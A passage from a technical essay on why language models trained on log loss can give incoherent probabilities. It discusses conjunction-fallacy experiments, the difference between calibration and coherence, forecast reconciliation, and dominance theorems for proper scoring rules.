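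A student who compares both statements may notice the problem. Log loss does not compare predictions across contexts, so the closer parallel is with experiments in which different people judged the conjunction and its part. At a forecasting conference in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group, mostly professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

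The forecasters did not contradict themselves, since each gave only one of the two estimates. If a training text contained each question followed by these answers, the optimum would reproduce both sets of estimates. A readout that took the geometric mean of the numbers the model might write would then make the conjunction more than three times as probable as its part. This incoherence would presumably come from the answers alone and not from the selection of writers, because the forecasters' views had nothing to do with the group they were in.

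Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. In another experiment, doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability. They ranked an item combining a likely and an unlikely symptom above the unlikely symptom alone, to almost the same degree whether or not both items were on the same list. When both were on the same list, doctors made the error 91% of the time on average.

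These rates do not apply to text in general, because Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to provoke the error. When they left out Linda's personality and background and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction as less likely than either of its parts. Graduate students with several statistics courses made the error in 36% of cases when they rated both statements on a scale. The experiments show that people write incoherent probabilities in certain predictable circumstances, but they do not measure how often such answers occur in a training text.

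Some indirect evidence suggests that language models acquire similar habits during pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two open models with different pretraining and tuned each one separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 human psychological biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment seems better when described by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Before instruction tuning, however, the two models' reported scores on three biases were close to zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, only one of the six scores differed significantly from zero, at 0.09. After tuning, all six were significant and ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. Pretraining seems to influence which biases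 a tuned model will have, but these scores are poor evidence that a base model already shows them in its answers.

### Reports and best guesses

Writers can make the optimum incoherent even if they are honest and well informed and their own beliefs are coherent. This can happen because reporting an event differs from guessing it, which Wagner and Abend illustrate with a biased coin. If people see the coin land and always report the result, the frequency of "heads" in their text equals the coin's probability of landing heads.

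Other writers know the coin's bias but have not seen the result. To predict it correctly as often as possible, they should always name the more likely side. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, "heads" would make up 70% of the reports but 100% of the guesses. Wagner and Abend call this guessing response prediction and argue that researchers often mistake the frequencies of the guesses for probabilities of events.

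The distinction affects coherence. Suppose two independent coins each have a 70% chance of landing heads, so the chance that both do is 49%. Writers who guess the more likely answer will answer "Yes" to "Did the first coin land heads?", "Yes" to the same question about the second coin, and "No" to "Did both land heads?".

| Question | Text by observers | Text by people who guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Did the first coin land heads?" | 0.70 | 1 |
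| "Did the second coin land heads?" | 0.70 | 1 |
| "Did both land heads?" | 0.49 | 0 |

The observers' frequencies are coherent, but the guessers' are as incoherent as three such answers can be, because they make each coin certain to land heads and yet give no chance that both will. Someone who bought tickets on the first two claims for 1 each, and sold a ticket on the third for nothing, would lose at least 1 however the coins landed. Yet each guess is the most accurate answer available, and each guesser may have coherent probabilities in mind, since the incoherence arises when the guesser turns a probability into a single word.

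This case matters because much text in question-and-answer form, from exam keys to advice columns, consists of people's best answers. The more consistently writers give the answer they think most likely, the less the frequency of "Yes" indicates how likely they think it is. Stating a probability in the text avoids this loss of information, and Wagner and Abend consider an explicit probability the most suitable output for learning about events. But a written probability is still only a writer's statement, and such statements can be incoherent across questions, as the numerical estimates of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were.

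### Is it a mistake to use the wording as evidence?

The defence that a question's wording is evidence applies to the selection example. The optimum gives A a probability of 0.667 after the positive wording and 0.25 after the negated one. A predictor that ignored the wording and answered 0.5 to both questions would get both frequencies wrong.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes a related puzzle. Someone rolls a fair die and reveals only one fact, either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, both statements are true, and the speaker picks one at random. A listener who hears the first statement and ignores how the speaker chose it might rule out 5 and 6 and give each remaining number a probability of 1/4. The correct probability is 1/3 for a 1 and 1/6 for a 3, because a 1 always leads to this statement and a 3 leads to it only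 half the time.

*Updating Probabilities* describes when a listener may ignore how a statement was selected, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. It requires that every result compatible with a statement lead to that statement equally often. A question, unlike a statement about the die, is compatible with every state of the case, so every state must lead to a given wording equally often. This is the assumption of uninformative wording that the proof of coherence needed. When it fails, the log-loss optimum correctly reflects the writers' selection, which makes its answers differ between wordings.

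The defence is right about the text, but Dragonevskiy points out that users do not choose their wording as the writers did. On a text like the one in Theorem 7, no model can both predict the text perfectly and give the same probability for a claim in every style. Dragonevskiy calls this a mismatch between what the loss rewards and what users need, and then trains models with a term added to the loss that compares contexts.

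In the selection example, whether 0.667 is the right probability depends on how the user chooses between the two wordings. If a user chooses by flipping a coin, A holds in half of the cases where they ask "Is A true?", but the model still gives a probability of 0.667. The model is calibrated on its training text but miscalibrated for this user. Another user might choose wordings as the writers did, perhaps because both have noticed the same signs of A, and for that user 0.667 is correct.

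The defence fails entirely when someone asks both questions about the same cases. If A holds in a share f of those cases, not-A holds in a share 1 − f. Calibration on both questions would require f = 0.667 and 1 − f = 0.75, which is impossible. Whatever f is, the two errors add up to at least 0.417, the amount by which the complement sum exceeds 1. The same problem affects anyone who compares a model's answers to a claim and its negation, or who combines answers from several prompts in one calculation.

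The optimum could still respond correctly to a context that explains how the wording was chosen. Suppose the training text included truthfully answered questionnaires which stated that a coin flip had decided the wording of each question. The frequencies after such a statement would be 0.5 for A and 0.5 for not-A, so the optimum would be coherent in those contexts but remain incoherent in the others.

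## Calibrated on average, inconsistent on single items

A model can give incoherent answers even when its training text is truthful and the writers' wording reveals nothing, because real models fall short of the exact minimum of log loss. Calibration studies can miss this incoherence because they measure only average calibration. A model can be perfectly calibrated on average over a set of claims and over their negations, even if its answers for each claim and its negation conflict.

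### Two calibrated forms that always conflict

Suppose researchers have descriptions of 1,000 patients, and A, the claim that the patient has a certain infection, is true of 500 of them. They give the model each description twice, in separate prompts, once with "Is A true?" and once with "Is A false?". The model answers 0.5 to every positive question. To the negated question it answers 0.9 for half of the patients and 0.1 for the rest, and it sorts them well:

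| Patients | A true | A false | Answer for A | Answer for not-A | Complement sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The positive answers are calibrated, since A is true of half the patients who received 0.5. The negated answers are calibrated too, since A is false for 90% of the patients who received 0.9 and for 10% of those who received 0.1. The complement sum averages exactly 1 over all patients, but for each individual patient it is either 1.4 or 0.6, when it should be 1.

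The two answers conflict because they are frequencies in different reference classes, or groups of cases. The positive answer is the frequency among all patients, while the negated answer is the frequency among patients with similar descriptions. Van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) describes a person who makes the same mistake about today's weather in Toronto. Asked for the probability of precipitation, the person consults an almanac and says 1/5, because about one day in five is wet. Asked for the probability of snow, the person looks outside at a cold, overcast December day and says 1/3. Each number may be the correct frequency for its own class of days, but snow is a form of precipitation, so it cannot be more probable than precipitation.

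Conjunctions allow the same kind of conflict. Suppose A is true of 180 out of 300 items, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 every time. It gives A-and-B a probability of 0.9 on 100 items, where both claims are true 90 times, and a probability of 0 on the other 200, where they are never both true. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, but on a third of the items the model gives A-and-B a probability 0.3 higher than A alone. The averages don't show this conflict, because the average for the conjunction is 0.3, which is below the 0.6 for A.

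### What calibration guarantees about the averages

The averages in these examples had to be coherent. Let a_i be the model's answer for A on item i of n, and let b_i be its answer for not-A.

1. If the positive form is calibrated, a fraction p of the items with answer p have A true. The answers in that group therefore add up to the number of items in it for which A is true.
2. Adding up the groups gives Σ a_i = the number of items for which A is true.
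3. In the same way, Σ b_i = the number of items for which A is false.
4. Every item falls into exactly one of these two counts, so Σ (a_i + b_i) = n, and the mean complement sum is 1.

The argument extends to any set of query forms. If the model is calibrated on each form over the same items, its average answer to each form equals the share of items for which that form's claim is true. These shares are coherent because they all describe the same items. For example, the model's average answer for a conjunction cannot exceed its average answer for either part.

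The forms must cover the same items. In the earlier example of truthful writers who chose their wording to fit the facts, the positive and the negated question applied to different cases. The probabilities for each question were calibrated on that question's cases, but the complement sum was 1.417.

Researchers can also use this result to test calibration without knowing the correct answers. If the mean complement sum differs from 1, at least one of the two forms is miscalibrated on those items, and the errors in their average probabilities add up to at least the difference. Li and colleagues report a mean complement sum of 0.736 for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities. The difference from 1 is 0.264, so at least one form was miscalibrated by half that, 0.132, or more on average.

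They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and found a mean complement sum of 1.054. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so a third of the statements "the label is X" were true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.380, which is about 0.047 too high and accounts for most of the 0.054 by which the mean sum exceeds 1.

Calibration on both forms therefore rules out a systematic lean towards "Yes" or "No", but it does not limit conflicts that cancel out across items. In the example with 1,000 patients, the signed deviations from 1 average zero, while the absolute deviations average 0.4. Reporting only the signed mean would hide these conflicts.

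### Information that one form leaves unused

Log loss differs between the two forms of the question in the first example. Answering 0.5 to every positive question gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats per item. The loss on the negated question is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats measures how much information about A the model uses for the negated question but not for the positive one. A model that answered the positive question with 1 minus its negated answer would have a loss of 0.325 nats on both, and its two answers would always sum to 1.

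Both prompts contain the same description of the patient. If truthful writers had written the text and their wording revealed nothing, the frequency of "Yes" after the positive question would also depend on that description. The constant answer of 0.5 would then be wrong in every context, although calibrated on average. Further training on log loss would tend to correct it, but only because it is inaccurate.

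In the conjunction example, the loss on A is 0.673 nats. The model's answers for A-and-B could be used to reduce it, because A must be true whenever A-and-B is. Suppose A is true of exactly 90 of the 100 items where the model gives A-and-B a probability of 0.9. A is then true of 90 of the other 200 items, and answering 0.9 for A on the first group and 0.45 on the second would reduce the loss to 0.567 nats.

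Neither form has to have a lower loss than the other. Suppose that A is true in half of all cases and that each description contains two clues, such as two lab results, each correct 80% of the time, with independent errors. A model that uses only the first clue for the positive question and only the second for the negated one is calibrated on both, with a loss of 0.500 nats on each.

The clues disagree in 32% of cases. If the first points to A and the second to not-A, the model gives each claim 0.8, for a sum of 1.6. If they point the other way, it gives each claim 0.2, for a sum of 0.4. A is true in half of the cases where the clues disagree, so both answers are off by 0.3. Comparing the two forms' answers item by item would reveal the problem, but comparing their average loss or calibration would not.

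### Reconciling the two answers

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use such disagreements to improve forecasts. They consider two models that predict the same event. To apply their method here, let f₁ be the model's answer for A and f₂ be 1 minus its answer for not-A, so that both are probabilities of A. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Find the items on which f₁ and f₂ differ by more than a chosen threshold ε. Let α be their share of all items.
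2. Separate the items where f₁ is higher from those where f₂ is higher. The larger of these two sets contains at least α/2 of all items.
3. Measure how often A is true in that set. The average values of f₁ and f₂ there are more than ε apart, so at least one of them misses the true frequency by ε/2 or more.
4. Shift the forecast with the larger error by the amount of that error, on every item in the set. Then start again with the new forecasts.

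Each shift reduces the forecast's mean squared error by the set's share of items times the square of the correction. This reduction is at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Mean squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. It ends only when the two forecasts agree to within ε on almost all items.

In the example with 1,000 patients, f₁ is 0.5 for every patient, while f₂ is 0.1 for half of them and 0.9 for the others. The first correction lowers f₁ to 0.1 for the patients where it was too high, and the second raises it to 0.9 for the rest. The squared error of f₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.17 after the first correction and to 0.09 after the second. The negated answers were already right and do not change.

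In the example with two clues, the procedure moves both forecasts to 0.5 wherever the clues disagree. Where the clues agree, both forecasts are already 0.8 or both are 0.2, so the procedure does not change them. The correct probabilities there are 0.94 and 0.06, because two agreeing clues are stronger evidence than one. The final forecasts are coherent but do not use all the information in the descriptions. Roth and colleagues emphasise that the procedure guarantees that the forecasts agree, but not that they are correct.

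The method requires known outcomes and enough items in each disputed set to estimate a frequency. It also assumes that the corrected forecast may take any form. Roth and colleagues point out that two equally accurate models can still disagree if both must belong to a fixed class, such as neural networks with a given architecture. A language model has this restriction, so it may not be able to represent the reconciled answers exactly. Most importantly, the method's first step compares two answers about the same item, and log loss includes no such comparison.

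### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that, under specific assumptions, a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated. The forecaster has a single probability distribution over all future events and each day gives the probability of rain for the next day, conditional on everything that has happened so far. A tester selects days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as choosing all days with a forecast close to 0.3. If the tester selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the share of rainy days among them will approach the average forecast for those days.

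In the proof, the forecaster's error is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each error has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand. A standard convergence theorem then shows that the average error tends to zero with probability 1.

This probability is the forecaster's own and need not match reality. In a comment on Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person's beliefs are coherent, but their forecasts will soon turn out to be wrong.

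Dawid considered his own theorem a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives temperatures even odds of exceeding certain values, and 80% of them do. The sensible response is to adjust future forecasts, but a coherent forecaster of the kind in the theorem has already ruled out lasting miscalibration, so has no reason to adjust.

The theorem also requires feedback after every forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if that person regards the events as independent. Events are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their joint probability.

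Coherent answers do not guarantee good calibration, even in expectation. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and we consider both equally likely. Before we see any toss, the coherent probability of heads is 0.5 for each of the next thousand tosses. But we know the share of heads will be near 0.9 or 0.1, so we expect to be badly calibrated. A language model that answers separate prompts with fixed parameters is in the same position, because it does not learn the correct answer to one prompt before it receives the next.

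The connection also depends on how we define calibration. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects comparing probabilities with long-run frequencies, on the grounds that those frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. Under the definition it proposes, which applies to a person's opinions as a whole, every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated.

### Calibration without a model of the events

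Calibration does not imply coherence, as the examples with patients and conjunctions showed. A forecaster can even be calibrated without understanding the events. Dawid notes that a forecaster who states the long-term frequency of rain every day will be calibrated, provided that this frequency does not change.

Oakes (1985) showed that no deterministic rule for computing forecasts from past data is calibrated for every possible pattern of weather. For any such rule, we can describe a climate where the probability of rain is 0.8 whenever the rule's forecast is 0.3, and 0.3 whenever the forecast is 0.7. Randomising the forecasts avoids this problem. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published what Roth and colleagues describe as the first algorithm that guarantees calibrated forecasts for any sequence of outcomes. The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses the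 outcomes, because the algorithm draws each forecast at random and the opponent cannot know it when choosing the outcome.

The algorithm must receive each outcome before it makes the next forecast, and its calibration is guaranteed only over a long run. It requires no assumptions about what causes rain. If one copy forecast rain and a separate copy forecast no rain, both would become calibrated, and over time their forecasts would sum to 1 on average. On a given day, however, the two randomly drawn forecasts could sum to much more or less than 1. Good calibration on two query forms is therefore poor evidence that a single set of beliefs produced the answers to both.

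In 1985, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticised calibration as a standard for judging forecasters. He argued that, over a long run with feedback, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, because each is almost certain to be calibrated according to their own probabilities. Over a short run, a calibration score is not a proper scoring rule and can reward forecasters for ignoring what they know.

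To illustrate the second criticism, suppose two forecasters know that exactly five of the next ten days will be rainy. One says 0.5 every day and is certain to be perfectly calibrated. The other can tell the days apart and honestly says 0.9 for five of them and 0.1 for the rest. This forecaster cannot be perfectly calibrated, because 90% of five days is 4.5 days. If it rains on four or all five of the days with a forecast of 0.9, the calibration error is 0.1 and the average log loss is 0.545 or 0.105, respectively, compared with 0.693 for the first forecaster. In both cases, the second forecaster's more informative predictions have a lower log loss but a worse calibration score.

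### Van Fraassen's argument from calibration to coherence

Van Fraassen nevertheless derives the probability axioms from calibration, using a stricter form of it. He first shows that carelessly pooling statements can hide incoherence. Suppose a forecaster gives the same three probabilities on each of 100 days: 0.3 for rain, 0.5 for rain or snow, and 0.3 for rain, snow or hail. If these occur on 0, 50 and 60 days respectively, then 60 of the 200 statements given a probability of 0.3 are true (30%), as are 50 of the 100 given 0.5. The forecaster appears perfectly calibrated despite giving "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than the narrower claim "rain or snow".

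This forecaster would fail a calibration test on each question separately, but the model in the example with 1,000 patients would pass. Van Fraassen's final test is more demanding because it pools only items that received the same answers to every question. He calls a set of answers potentially calibrated if, in some possible world with enough such items, each answer would come as close as we like to the frequency with which its claim is true. He proves that a person's probabilities for a subject are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the probability axioms.

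If a model assigns 0.70 to A and 0.60 to not-A, the two answers cannot both be accurate, because they sum to 1.30 and the actual frequencies of A and not-A must sum to 1. On any set of items that all received these two answers, however large, the two errors therefore add up to at least 0.30, so at least one answer is off by 0.15 or more.

Roth and colleagues describe a related test, cross-calibration, which checks two forecasters on the occasions when one said p and the other said p′. If p and p′ differ, they cannot both be right. Among the 1,000 patients, the test examines the 500 who received 0.5 for A and 0.9 for not-A. A is true of only 10% of them, so the answers of 0.5 for A fail. Calibration studies that test one query form at a time never isolate this group, so a good result in them does not support van Fraassen's conclusion.

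Van Fraassen's argument rests on the principle that a judgement is unreasonable if it could not succeed, and he defines success as matching the frequency of the claimed events. The principle applies to a language model's answers if we read them as probabilities of A and not-A, but not if we read them only as predictions of the next token, because those can match the text even when they are incoherent as probabilities of the claims.

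### Calibration and coherence in the same models

Matta and colleagues measured both calibration and coherence, but only in post-trained models. Their main experiments used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and three methods of estimating its confidence in an answer. For verbal confidence, the model answered a question and then stated the probability that its answer was correct. For the logit-based method, they asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". For SliCK, they sampled 16 answers to the same question, grouped them by meaning and used each group's share of the answers as the confidence estimate.

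The coherence test used 1,500 questions that require two steps, such as finding the mayor of the city where someone was born. It compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, after the model was given the correct answer to the first. The second step should be easier, so higher confidence on the full question counted as a violation. SliCK produced violations on 31.0% of questions, compared with 4.9% for verbal confidence.

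The lower rate does not mean that verbal confidence was more coherent. The stated probabilities were almost always close to 1, and an estimate that is always 1 can never be higher on the full question than on its second step. When the model gave several different answers to one question, their stated probabilities were clearly incoherent, because their sum exceeded 1 by an average of 5.055.

None of the estimates in the experiment was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.251 for SliCK and 0.700 and 0.778 for the other two methods. The results therefore do not show that a calibrated model can be incoherent. The worked examples are better evidence for that claim.

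The rate of 31% is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model is sure that someone was born in Paris and knows the mayor of Paris, but the person was born in a small town. The model will be confident about the full question but unsure about the mayor once it is told the right town. Its probabilities can still be coherent, because its answer to the full question was about a different city. An appendix describes the comparison question as the first step instead of the second, which would create a similar difficulty, because a model could be unsure whether someone was born in Lyon or Paris and still be sure that the country was France.

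With only 16 samples per question, sampling error will often give two equal levels of confidence slightly different shares, and half of these differences will look like violations. Matta and colleagues ran smaller tests on other models and found violation rates from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

They also tested whether changes that improve calibration improve coherence. They compared a Llama model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. In another comparison, they told a smaller Llama model to reason step by step. They also compared SliCK estimates based on 4 samples with estimates based on 16.

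| Change | Calibration error | Gap in the product rule for two-step questions | Gap between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.365 → 0.325 | 15% larger | |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.271 → 0.212 | 0.244 → 0.144 | 0.498 → 0.488 |
| 16 samples instead of 4 | 0.436 → 0.339 | | 0.438 → 0.508 |

The results are more mixed than Matta and colleagues' summary that common interventions reduce calibration error but leave structural violations unchanged. Reinforcement learning slightly improved calibration but widened the product-rule gap, which supports their view that the two properties are separate. Step-by-step reasoning improved both, though it hardly affected the gap between paraphrases. One possible explanation is that reasoning leads the model to work through the first step even when it sees only the full question, so its answers to the full question and to the separate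 steps rely on more of the same information.

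## When log loss does penalise incoherence, and by how much

Under the dominance theorem, which covers log loss, every incoherent set of answers has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible world. The theorem assumes that the loss scores all the answers and that the same state of the world settles them. Training text seldom meets both assumptions, so the theorem seldom gives a model trained on log loss a reason to become coherent.

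### The dominance theorem

The first version comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined coherence in two ways, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recount in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. The first definition is the absence of a Dutch book. He had misgivings about it because people who must trade at their stated prices might choose those prices with the opponent's opinions in mind. His second definition needs no opponent. Each probability incurs a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth, coded as 1 or 0, and a set of probabilities is incoherent if some other set has a lower total penalty in every possible world. He proved that the two definitions agree. The second suits a language model better because training scores the model's probabilities without any betting.

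The proof is geometric. Two answers, one for A and one for not-A, are the coordinates of a point in a square. The two possible worlds are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent answers lie on the line between them. From any point off this line, moving to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to both corners. The same argument works for more claims, with more dimensions and more corners.

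Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result from squared error to other scores. Their theorem has four hypotheses:

- The list of claims is finite, although there may be infinitely many possible worlds.
- One world determines the truth of every claim on the list.
- The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual claims.
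- The scoring rule is strictly proper and continuous.

Under these conditions, for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every world. If a set is coherent, every other set has a higher total penalty than it in at least one world.

Later work relaxed the last two hypotheses. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) describes proofs that do not need the total to be a sum, and identifies the weakest condition that can replace continuity. An example from Schervish and colleagues shows that some such condition is necessary. Under the discontinuous rule in their example, no coherent set dominates a particular incoherent set.

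Log loss is continuous, but it is infinite when a forecaster gives a true claim a probability of 0 or a false one a probability of 1. The geometric argument fails at some of these points, so Predd and colleagues prove this case separately. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 1 and not-A a probability of 0.5. The total loss is 0.693 if A is true and infinite if A is false. Changing the second probability to 0 makes the pair coherent and reduces the loss to 0 if A is true, but the loss is still infinite if A is false. Predd and colleagues therefore move the coherent pair slightly towards 0 and 1, the correct probabilities if A is false. With 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.211 if A is true and 4.605 if A is false, both lower than the original losses. Language models avoid the problem because the softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

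### The saving for two answers

In the running example, A has a probability of 0.70 and not-A has a probability of 0.60. The table compares these probabilities with a coherent pair under each score, assuming that only "Yes" or "No" can follow and that both answers are truthful.

| Score | Answers for A and not-A | Total if A is true | Total if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
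| Squared error | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Log loss | 0.70 and 0.60 | 1.273 | 1.715 |
| Log loss | 0.555 and 0.445 | 1.178 | 1.619 |

The coherent pair saves 0.045 in either world under squared error and about 0.095 nats under log loss. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.)

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, derive a formula for the log-loss saving. If a is the answer for A and b the answer for not-A, the largest saving that a coherent pair can guarantee is

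−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For 0.70 and 0.60 this gives 0.095. Any probability for A between 0.529 and 0.576, with its complement for not-A, lowers the loss whether A is true or false, but 0.555 maximises the smaller of the two reductions.

The penalty for a small gap is very small because it grows roughly with the square of the gap. It is about 0.01 nats for answers of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.0001 nats for 0.5 and 0.51. The same gap is penalised more near certainty. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but their penalty under the formula is 0.057 nats.

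The third answer in the example, 0.75 for A-and-B, increases the guaranteed reduction in log loss. The best coherent replacement gives 0.626 to both A and A-and-B, and 0.374 to not-A, which reduces log loss by at least 0.154 nats in every world.

The theorem guarantees a lower total loss, but the loss on one of the questions may rise. If A is true, changing its probability from 0.70 to 0.555 raises the loss on "Is A true?" from 0.357 to 0.589. The total falls only because the loss on "Is A false?" drops from 0.916 to 0.589. This may help explain a result from Paleka and colleagues, who adjusted a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent with its answers to related questions and found that its forecasts did not become more accurate.

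### Answers that one world does not settle

The table assumed that "Yes" follows exactly one of the two questions. In a training text, the questions usually come from different passages, whose writers may be discussing different cases or disagreeing about the same one. All four combinations of answers can then occur:

| Answer after "Is A true?" | Answer after "Is A false?" | Log loss with 0.70 and 0.60 | Log loss with 0.555 and 0.445 |
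|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1.273 | 1.178 |
| No | Yes | 1.715 | 1.619 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.868 | 1.398 |
| No | No | 2.120 | 1.398 |

The incoherent pair has a lower loss when "Yes" follows both questions, so the coherent pair no longer dominates it. If "Yes" follows the two questions with frequencies of 0.70 and 0.60, as in the text imagined earlier, switching to the coherent pair raises the average loss by 0.093 nats per pair of questions.

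This is consistent with the theorem. When all four combinations are possible, every pair of probabilities matches some weighting of them. So although 0.70 and 0.60 are incoherent as probabilities of A and not-A, they are coherent as predictions of tokens, and the theorem implies that no other pair can dominate them.

The same distinction limits a result by Dragonevskiy, who extends the theorem for squared error to partial forms of coherence. He concludes that a penalty for incoherence does not conflict with accuracy at the optimum. This is true of accuracy about the claims, but not of accuracy in predicting a text like the one in his Theorem 7. In the earlier example with frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, a model that assigns the claim a probability of 0.5 in both styles has an average log loss 0.082 nats above the minimum.

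### How log loss corrects incoherent answers

Log loss does penalise incoherence when a text contains both questions about the same cases and answers them truthfully, as a set of exercises with an answer key might. (This is one way to meet the sufficient conditions for a coherent optimum.) Let f be the share of cases in which A is true. A model that answers 0.70 and 0.60 in every case then has the following excess loss:

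| Share f with A true | Excess on "Is A true?" | Excess on "Is A false?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 0.555 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 0.90 | 0.116 | 0.551 | 0.667 |

The total is never below 0.095, because the coherent pair's log loss is at least that much lower whether or not A is true. But each column depends only on f and the answer to its own question. If f is 0.70, the first answer is already right, so training changes only the second.

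Training can temporarily make the answers less coherent. Suppose f is 0.90 and the positive question is much more common, so training corrects the answer to that question first. The model's answer for A rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while its answer for not-A is still 0.60. The loss falls, but the complement sum rises from 1.30 to 1.50. The sum reaches 1 only when the second answer falls to 0.10.

A coherent pair of answers can also have a higher log loss than an incoherent pair. With f at 0.90, the coherent answers 0.30 and 0.70 have an excess loss of 1.588, more than twice that of the incoherent answers 0.70 and 0.60. The theorem guarantees only that, for each incoherent pair, some coherent pair has a lower loss.

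If coherence comes from correcting individual answers, more accurate models should tend to be more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found this pattern in 15 post-trained models that forecast stock returns. Models with lower mean squared error tended to have a lower profit that a Dutch book could guarantee against them, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That profit varied by a factor of about 100, while mean squared error ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The correlation doesn't establish what made the models coherent, and post-training may have affected both measures.

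### When one question is rare

The theorem still applies when one question is more common than the other, because Predd and colleagues allow a different strictly proper scoring rule for each claim, and log loss multiplied by a positive weight is still strictly proper. The best coherent replacement then stays closer to the answer to the more common question.

Suppose that "Is A true?" appears in a text nine times for every time "Is A false?" appears about the same case. The coherent pair with the largest guaranteed saving is now 0.673 and 0.327. It saves 0.167 nats over the ten questions, or 0.017 per question, compared with 0.048 per question when the two are equally common. The guaranteed saving per negated question stays below 0.184 nats however many positive questions we add, so the number of times the rarer question appears limits the penalty for incoherence.

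If the text never contains the negated question, the penalty is zero. Answers of 0.70 to "Is A true?" and 0.60 to "Is A false?" then have the same loss as answers of 0.70 and 0.30, because the loss doesn't include the second answer. Even thousands of truthful answers to the first question would not directly constrain the model's answer to the second.

### The penalty compared with other differences in loss

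Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so the penalty also depends on how often the questions occur. Suppose that a pair of questions like the one in the example occurs once per billion tokens and that the same world settles both answers. Making the answers coherent would then lower the average loss by at least 0.095 divided by a billion, or about 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. The frequency is only an assumption, but a pair that occurred once per million tokens would contribute only about 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

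Developers look for much larger improvements. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a language model with about 51 million active parameters. Four lowered the loss, by 0.019 to 0.098 nats per token on average. The smallest gain is about 200 million times the saving from the pair of questions.

The reduction in loss is also far smaller than the random variation between training runs. Sengupta repeated each configuration with a second random seed, which changed the initial parameters and the training data, and estimated a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation was 0.008 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. Incoherent pairs that each offer a reduction of 0.095 nats would have to occur about once every 26 tokens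 to match even the smaller of these values. A million different claims, each with one such pair per billion tokens, would together contribute about 0.0001 nats.

Developers would probably not notice such a pair in their validation loss, the average loss on text held out of training. Sengupta's validation text has about 10 million tokens, so it has only about a 1% chance of containing a given pair this rare. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger validation text of 838 million tokens, but even that would contain the pair less than once on average.

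Training may still correct the answers even though their effect on average loss is small. The effect is small because the questions are rare, but whenever one occurs, its answer contributes to the update like any other token. In the longest runs by Ajroldi and colleagues, with 300 billion tokens, the pair would occur about 300 times, which might be enough for a model to learn both answers. Most individual facts in a training text are also rare and have a similarly small effect on average loss. The comparison does show that a model can have an excellent loss while remaining incoherent on a great many claims, and that an improvement in loss is almost no evidence that its answers have become more coherent. If a model lacks the capacity to fit everything, using that capacity for common patterns also reduces its loss more.

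### Prompts that never occur in training

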